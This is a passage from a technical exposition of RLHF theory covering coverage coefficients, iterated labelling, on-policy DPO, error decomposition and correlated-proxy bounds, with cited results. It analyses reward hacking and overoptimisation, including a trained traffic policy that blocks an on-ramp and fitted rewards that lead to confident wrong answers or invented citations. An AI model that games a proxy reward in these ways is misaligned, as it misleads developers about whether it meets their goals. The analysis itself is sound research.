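If raters compare responses from an intermediate policy π₁, the relevant ratio for the next policy π₂ is π₂/π₁ instead of π₂/π_ref, so several short moves can replace one long one. Gao and colleagues assume that √KL adds up across rounds, as it roughly did within their training runs. Under that assumption, each of four equal moves has 1/16 of the KL divergence of the single long move. A move of 27 nats becomes four moves of 1.7 nats, and the lower bound on the coverage coefficient falls from 6 × 10^11 to about 5 per move.

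Under the same assumption, and with a and b held constant, their formula predicts that k rounds add b·d·log k to the final true reward. This cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the formula fails at very short distances.

Old comparisons are worth keeping when new ones are collected. With k equal batches, each kind of pair's share of the pooled data is at least 1/k of its share of the newest batch. Pooling can therefore raise the coverage coefficient by at most a factor of k, and it provides k times as many comparisons.

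Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of labelling, reward fitting and PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and pooling all the comparisons worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was robust, but policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

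#### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of this benefit without new labels. They periodically refit the reward model, giving each old comparison the weight

[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The weighted loss estimates the loss on the current policy's pairs. They report better results than PPO and DPO on summarisation and chat.

Exact reweighting is practical only for policies close to the reference, because each comparison's weight is the product of two probability ratios. For a single prompt and a C^π of 100, the effective number of comparisons falls by a factor of 10,000, so 100,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 10. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which is at least e^54 for a policy 27 nats from the reference. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

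#### How quickly coverage can improve

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO with a new batch of labels from the current policy in each round. Their theorem assumes that

- raters follow the Bradley–Terry model,
- each policy reweights π_ref by exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩), where φ is a list of d known features,
- some weights θ*, at a distance of at most R from zero, give the KL-penalised optimum, and
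- the optimum's responses vary in every direction of feature space.

The coverage coefficient C(r) describes how well the worst policy within distance r of θ* covers the optimum, by comparing the variation in features under two policies. It is at most e^(2r) and may be much smaller, but the theorem also requires it to grow fairly regularly with r.

If the current weights are within r of θ*, a batch of n comparisons brings the next weights within r′ of it, where r′² is about A·C(r)/n. The factor A depends on β, d and the other constants. Weights closer to θ* improve the coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The table shows this recursion for R = 5, C(r) = e^(2r) and A/n = 0.0005.

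| Rounds completed | Bound on the distance from θ* | Coverage coefficient for the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 760 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 1.05 |

If all four batches came from π_ref, the same formula would give a distance of 1.7, and reaching 0.023 would take about 20,000 batches. However, the first batch must be large enough. With batches 40% of this size, the bound after one round would exceed 5, and the theorem would not guarantee any progress.

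With on-policy labels and β of order 1/R, reaching a distance τ takes the larger of R²/τ² and C(R)·log(R/τ) comparisons, up to constants and logarithms in n. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method using only comparisons from π_ref needs on the order of C(R)/τ². They call this an exponential separation, which is true of the factor multiplying C(R), since it falls from 1/τ² to log(R/τ). The total number of comparisons falls by at most a factor of about C(R)/R², because the term R²/τ² remains. Each batch must also contain at least on the order of C(R) comparisons, so if C(R) were as large as the density-ratio coefficients in the first table, the first batch would be too large to collect.

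In their summarisation experiment, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and then got worse. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for chat, using labels from another reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three epochs of offline DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in its three rounds.

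These results support collecting new labels, but they do not test the predicted saving. The on-policy runs received new labels in every round, so they used several times as many as the offline runs. The experiments also measured win rates and reward scores, not coverage.

Kim and colleagues warn against updating the reference policy in the KL penalty along with the data. If each round penalises divergence from the previous policy, the exact optimum after K rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(K·r̂/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by K. REBEL, a method that works this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the drift rose to 44.1%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small.

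### Choosing diverse pairs in advance

Developers can also improve coverage before training by choosing which responses raters compare. Suppose 1% of π_ref's responses cite a source and the reward depends partly on whether they do. Only about 2% of random pairs then differ in this respect, so most labels carry no information about how citing a source affects the reward. If half the responses cite a source, half the random pairs differ, and developers can make every pair differ by matching each response that cites a source with one that doesn't. Ideally, the two responses should still be close in overall quality.

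Kim and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm based on optimal experimental design. Before training, the algorithm computes a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that limits the uncertainty about every response's reward relative to a baseline for the same prompt. Each batch takes half its data from this distribution and half from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough, each with on the order of d·R²/τ² comparisons, where τ now measures the error in reward differences under the optimum. The bound contains no coverage coefficient and does not require the optimum's responses to vary in every direction.

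The guarantee still assumes that the features are known and that the reward is linear in them. The algorithm must also optimise over all possible responses to each prompt, which is impossible for a language model. A practical version would have to choose from a pool of sampled responses, and it could not learn the value of a feature that none of those responses has.

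## What coverage cannot show: whether the reward is the right one

The bounds so far compare the learned reward r̂ with r*, the reward that the raters' labels express. Developers may want something else, such as correct answers, which raters reward only imperfectly. Let r_goal be the reward that expresses what the developers want, and let r_∞ be the reward in the class ℛ that maximum likelihood would select with unlimited data. The total error of the learned reward has three parts:

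r̂ − r_goal =

(r̂ − r_∞), the estimation error,

+ (r_∞ − r*), the approximation error,

+ (r* − r_goal), the target error.

Estimation error shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. Approximation error arises when ℛ omits r* and remains however large n is. Target error depends on the raters and their instructions, so neither more data nor a larger ℛ reduces it.

The change-of-measure inequality applies to each part. If their root-mean-square sizes under π_ref are ε_est, ε_app and ε_target, after the best shift for each prompt, the average error under π is at most

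√C^π · (ε_est + ε_app + ε_target).

For example, an approximation error of 0.03 contributes 0.3 to the bound at C^π = 100, for any n.

Developers can measure the combined effect of the first two errors by collecting more labels. If many raters judge the same fresh pairs, their vote shares estimate the preference probabilities under r*, which developers can compare with the predictions of r̂. More labels don't help measure target error. If two companies with different goals hire the same raters, they get labels with the same distribution, so no calculation on the labels can show which company's goal they fit. The transfer bound also holds for target error, but using it requires measuring ε_target in another way.

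### Confident answers and invented citations

Suppose developers want correct answers, but raters can't check correctness and prefer a confident tone. For every question, half of π_ref's answers are confident and half are hedged. 60% of the confident answers are correct, as are 80% of the hedged ones. The raters' labels reflect a reward of 2 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, and the learned reward matches this exactly.

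At π = π_ref, the KL divergence is zero, C^π is 1 and ε² is zero, so every quantity in the coverage bound has its best possible value. Yet r̂ ranks every confident wrong answer above every hedged correct one. If r_goal is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the root-mean-square target error is about 1.2. A policy that always answers confidently has a C^π of only 2. Compared with π_ref, its reward rises from 1 to 2 under both r̂ and r*, while its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Coverage and realisability hold, but reward validity, the agreement between what the labels express and what the developers want, does not.

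Suppose raters reward correctness, and π_ref's answers cite a source exactly when they are correct. A reward for citing a source then fits the labels as well as a reward for correctness, and both have an ε² of zero. If fitting selects the citation reward, training may produce wrong answers with invented citations.

Here the labels are valid, but the coverage assumption fails. π_ref never gives a wrong answer with a citation, so C^π is infinite for a policy that does. The feature-based coefficient C_lin is also infinite, because the compared pairs never separate the two features. If π_ref gave such answers rarely, a policy that gave only such answers would have a very large C^π, as with the rare misjudged response. The problem is therefore visible in the coefficient, unlike in the example of confident tone.

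New labels on the optimised policy's answers would correct the citation reward if raters noticed that the citations were invented, but not if they took a citation as proof of correctness. In that case, target error would be zero under π_ref and large under π, and only checking the answers themselves would reveal the error.

### When the reward class omits the labels' reward

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study how approximation error affects two-stage RLHF and DPO. Their reward class is linear in d_R features. Their policies are loglinear, which means that the log-probability of a response is linear in d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. The true reward is not linear, but some linear reward is within ε_sup of it at every response. Omitting coverage factors and the cost of the KL penalty, they bound regret as follows,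 up to constants in the terms with n:

- two-stage RLHF: √(d_R/n) + 2·ε_sup
- DPO: d_P/(β·n) + the smaller of 2·ε_sup and a constant times β·KL(π_θ‖π_β)

Here π_β is the KL-penalised optimum for the true reward, and π_θ is the best loglinear policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can remove its extra error by setting β on the order of 1/√n, if this KL divergence stays bounded, but that two-stage RLHF cannot remove its extra error.

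Coverage does not multiply ε_sup, because a reward whose error is at most ε_sup everywhere also has an average error of at most ε_sup under any policy. But maximum likelihood may not select that reward. Suppose there are four responses, raters compare only y₁ with y₂ and y₁ with y₄, and candidate rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

| Response | Features | True reward | A linear reward within 0.1 | Fitted reward |
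|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | (0.01, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| y₃ | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The labels show that y₂ is better than y₁ by 0.1, but their features differ by only 0.01, so the fit gives the first feature the largest weight allowed, 1. A policy that maximises the fitted reward answers y₃ and has a regret of 0.9, while 2·ε_sup is at most 0.2. The bound for two-stage RLHF therefore seems to require the fit to converge to the closest linear reward. Otherwise, poor coverage can greatly magnify a small approximation error.

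The claimed advantage of DPO also depends on a strong condition. DPO's extra term is proportional to the amount by which the best loglinear policy falls short of the penalised optimum, because J(π_β) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π_β). Nika and colleagues limit the size of the policy's weights, so every policy in the class keeps some probability on poor responses. For a fixed class, the shortfall then approaches a positive constant as β falls. DPO does better only if its policy class suits the problem better than the reward class does. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO does worse than π_ref because only the reward class is suitable.

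### Low average error and a bad optimal policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues study which data distributions make a low reward error sufficient for low regret. They measure the error as the average absolute difference between r̂ and the true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for an error tolerance δ and a regret limit L if, for every r̂ with an error of at most δ, every policy that is optimal under r̂ has regret below L. A single r̂ that fails this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if training would be very unlikely to produce it.

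Any distribution that gives every response positive probability is safe if the error δ is small enough. For a single prompt, δ < L·p_min/√2 is sufficient, where p_min is the smallest probability of any response. With p_min = 0.0005 and L = 0.1, this condition requires an error below 0.000035. Fluri and colleagues show that their general version of the condition is tight up to a factor of √2.

Conversely, a distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below δ. This is because a learned reward r̂ can give those responses the highest score and equal the true reward on all others. Its average error is then below δ, but that policy is optimal for it.

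Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If there are at least 1/δ such bad policies and no two share a response, the probabilities of their responses add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's responses must have a total probability of at most δ. For δ = 0.01, a hundred bad policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Each style can be a separate policy, and the data can't include every style often.

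They also describe the safe distributions exactly with a set of linear inequalities. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, so developers can't use the inequalities to check their data.

#### What a penalty changes

When training penalises the policy for leaving π_ref, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees that the learned policy has lower regret than π_ref, if the data distribution gives every response positive probability and π_ref is not optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed penalty and δ, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives the responses of some worst policy a low enough total probability. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the responses in the data are sampled from π_ref. In that setting, the data distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, π_ref gives some bad response a low enough probability.

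The type of penalty matters when π_ref supplies the data. Suppose that all true rewards are 0, that one response has probability q under π_ref, and that r̂ overrates this response by just enough for the optimal policy to give it half the time. The table shows how much r̂ must overrate the response at β = 0.1, and the resulting average absolute error.

| q | Overrating, KL | Average error, KL | Overrating, chi-squared | Average error, chi-squared |
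|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.69 | 0.0007 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10^−6 | 1.4 | 0.0000014 | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| 10^−9 | 2.1 | 0.000000002 | 50,000,000 | 0.05 |

Under the KL penalty, the average error needed to mislead the policy approaches zero as q does, so no positive tolerance rules out this failure. Under the chi-squared penalty, the error needed stays at about β/2. This is consistent with the general theorem, whose threshold for how rare the bad responses must be depends on the penalty.

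Developers lose the chi-squared protection if they measure only preference probabilities, because overrating one response, no matter by how much, affects at most a fraction 2q of the pairs. Limiting r̂ to the range from 0 to 1 restores the protection. With this limit, even the KL-penalised policy would give the response with q = 10^−6 only 2.2% of the time.

#### Why the positive bounds still hold

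The change-of-measure inequality holds for every r̂ and every policy, but the bound it gives depends on the policy's coverage coefficient. Fluri and colleagues fix δ and L first and then consider the worst r̂, whose optimal policy may be very poorly covered. The coverage bound can then be about 1, as in the example with one rare misjudged response, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

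Fluri and colleagues' sufficient condition is a form of all-policy coverage, because 1/p_min is the coefficient C_glo when there is a single prompt. Single-policy guarantees avoid this requirement by using pessimism or a chi-squared penalty and by measuring regret against a well-covered comparator. Fluri and colleagues measure it against the best policy, which the data may not cover.

They acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

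### Proxies that correlate with the goal

The theorems in both groups assume that r̂ has a small average error relative to the reward that matters. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the reward used in training, which it calls a proxy, correlates with the true reward on π_ref's behaviour. The proxy can be learned or written by hand. Unlike a mean squared difference, a correlation does not depend on the units of the two rewards, which is useful because a goal such as accuracy has no natural scale.

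Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for a proxy reward earns less true reward than π_ref. In one of their simulations, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but a policy trained only on speed stops a car on a highway on-ramp, so the main traffic flows quickly while the cars behind the stopped car never arrive.

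Let z_proxy and z_goal be the two rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, and let ρ > 0 be their correlation. The difference z_proxy − ρ·z_goal has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under π_ref. Applying the change of measure to this difference and rearranging gives

E_π[z_goal] ≥ (1/ρ) · ( E_π[z_proxy] − √((1 − ρ²)·(C^π − 1)) ).

If the right-hand side is positive, π is better than π_ref. At ρ = 0.9 and C^π = 11, it is positive only when the proxy rises by more than 1.4 standard deviations.

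Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case over all rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy. With P = E_π[z_proxy], it is

ρ·P − √((1 − ρ²)·(C^π − 1 − P²)).

The sharper bound gives a better estimate of the guaranteed improvement, and training against it can lead to a different policy. But it does not show that any additional policies improve on π_ref, because both bounds become positive at the same value of P.

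Neither bound is guaranteed to be useful. For any ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some covered policy improves both rewards, but the lower bound is never positive.

#### Actions and occupancy

In problems with many steps, C^π must compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting the change in action probabilities is not enough for a broad class of penalties, including KL and chi-squared.

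In Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexample, with a discount factor of 0.99, π_ref moves from a good state to a permanently bad one with probability 1% per step. A policy that raises this to 2% reduces the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states from a half to a third. The action and occupancy penalties are the same when a language model writes a single response to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for multi-turn conversations and for models that use tools.

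They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | π_ref | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
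| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevent the collapse that occurs without one. The occupancy penalty has a large advantage in insulin dosing and the tomato grid, which supports the argument about many steps. In RLHF, the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with win rates over π_ref between 52% and 54%, while one of the five KL runs fell to 12%.

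Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which developers don't have in practice. In the RLHF experiment, the "true" reward was itself a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the proxy had 70 million. They avoided training a policy on the larger model because, with enough optimisation, the policy could hack it too. The RLHF result therefore concerns agreement between two reward models, not with a human goal.

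### Evidence for a correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction f of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the two rewards is at least 1 − f. But when the evidence for a small error comes from preference labels, the bound applies only to the learned reward's correlation with r*, and its correlation with r_goal remains unknown.

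Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the correlation ρ. They trained policies with several values of ρ and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. But the worst case depends on the assumed ρ, so a good worst-case return is not evidence that the real correlation is that high.

Measuring the goal directly on a random sample of π_ref's responses, for instance with an answer key or by checking the sources, would give better evidence. If the scores are roughly normal, m measurements estimate the correlation with a standard error of about (1 − ρ²)/√m. With 400 measurements, a correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.04. In the confident-tone example, the correlation is about −0.22, and 400 checked answers would almost certainly show that it is not positive. In the citation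 example, the correlation is perfect under π_ref, so the check would find no problem.

Random mistakes by the people checking the responses usually lower the measured correlation, so the resulting bound is too cautious. A bias the checkers share with the raters can raise the correlation. For example, if both groups favoured a confident tone, the labels would look more valid than they are.

Even a well-measured correlation guarantees improvement only for policies close to π_ref. The earlier PPO run with an ordinary reward model had a C^π of at least 9,900. At 9,900, a rise of three standard deviations in the proxy would guarantee an improvement only if ρ were above 0.9995. As with the win-rate test on fresh labels, it is much easier to check the new policy directly, by measuring the goal on its responses. With 400 answers from each policy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is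 at most 3.5 percentage points.

### Closeness as a safeguard when the reward is wrong

Staying near π_ref can also limit harm without any assumption about the reward. Suppose a fraction p of π_ref's responses cause some harm. If no response is more than M times as likely under π as under π_ref, at most a fraction M·p of π's responses cause it. A limit on C^π allows a harm rate of up to p + √((C^π − 1)·p·(1 − p)), and a limit on KL divergence allows more. The table shows the highest harm rate that each limit allows, with the KL limit set to log 16.

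| Harm rate under π_ref | C∞^π ≤ 16 | C^π ≤ 16 | KL ≤ 2.8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 0.16% | 3.9% | 37% |
| 10^−6 | 0.0016% | 0.39% | 24% |

Best-of-16 sampling always meets the first limit, even if its reward model scores harmful responses above harmless ones. Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer, which Laidlaw and colleagues cite, also limits the density ratio, because it samples at random from a top fraction of π_ref's behaviour instead of taking the maximum.

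This argument is useful only if π_ref's failures are rare. In the confident-tone example, 30% of its answers are wrong, so a limit of M = 16 would allow every answer to be wrong. Severity matters too. Suppose π_ref causes a harm of size 1,000,000 with probability 10^−9, so its average harm is 0.001. A limit of C∞^π ≤ 16 keeps a policy's average harm at or below 0.016, but a policy with C^π = 16 can have an average harm of about 120.

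Someone must also have checked π_ref on the prompts and in the setting where the new policy will operate. Rare harms are difficult to check for. Three million harmless responses in a row show only that the harm rate is below one in a million, at 95% confidence. If harm builds up over many steps, the limit has to apply to whole trajectories or to occupancy measures, because small changes in each action can add up.

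Many trained language models are too far from π_ref for this safeguard to work. At 27 nats, a policy can almost always give a kind of response that π_ref gives once in 500 billion responses. A stricter limit would reduce the possible harm but also restrict improvement. If π_ref gives a correct answer once in 10,000 responses, a policy limited to M = 16 can give it at most 0.16% of the time.
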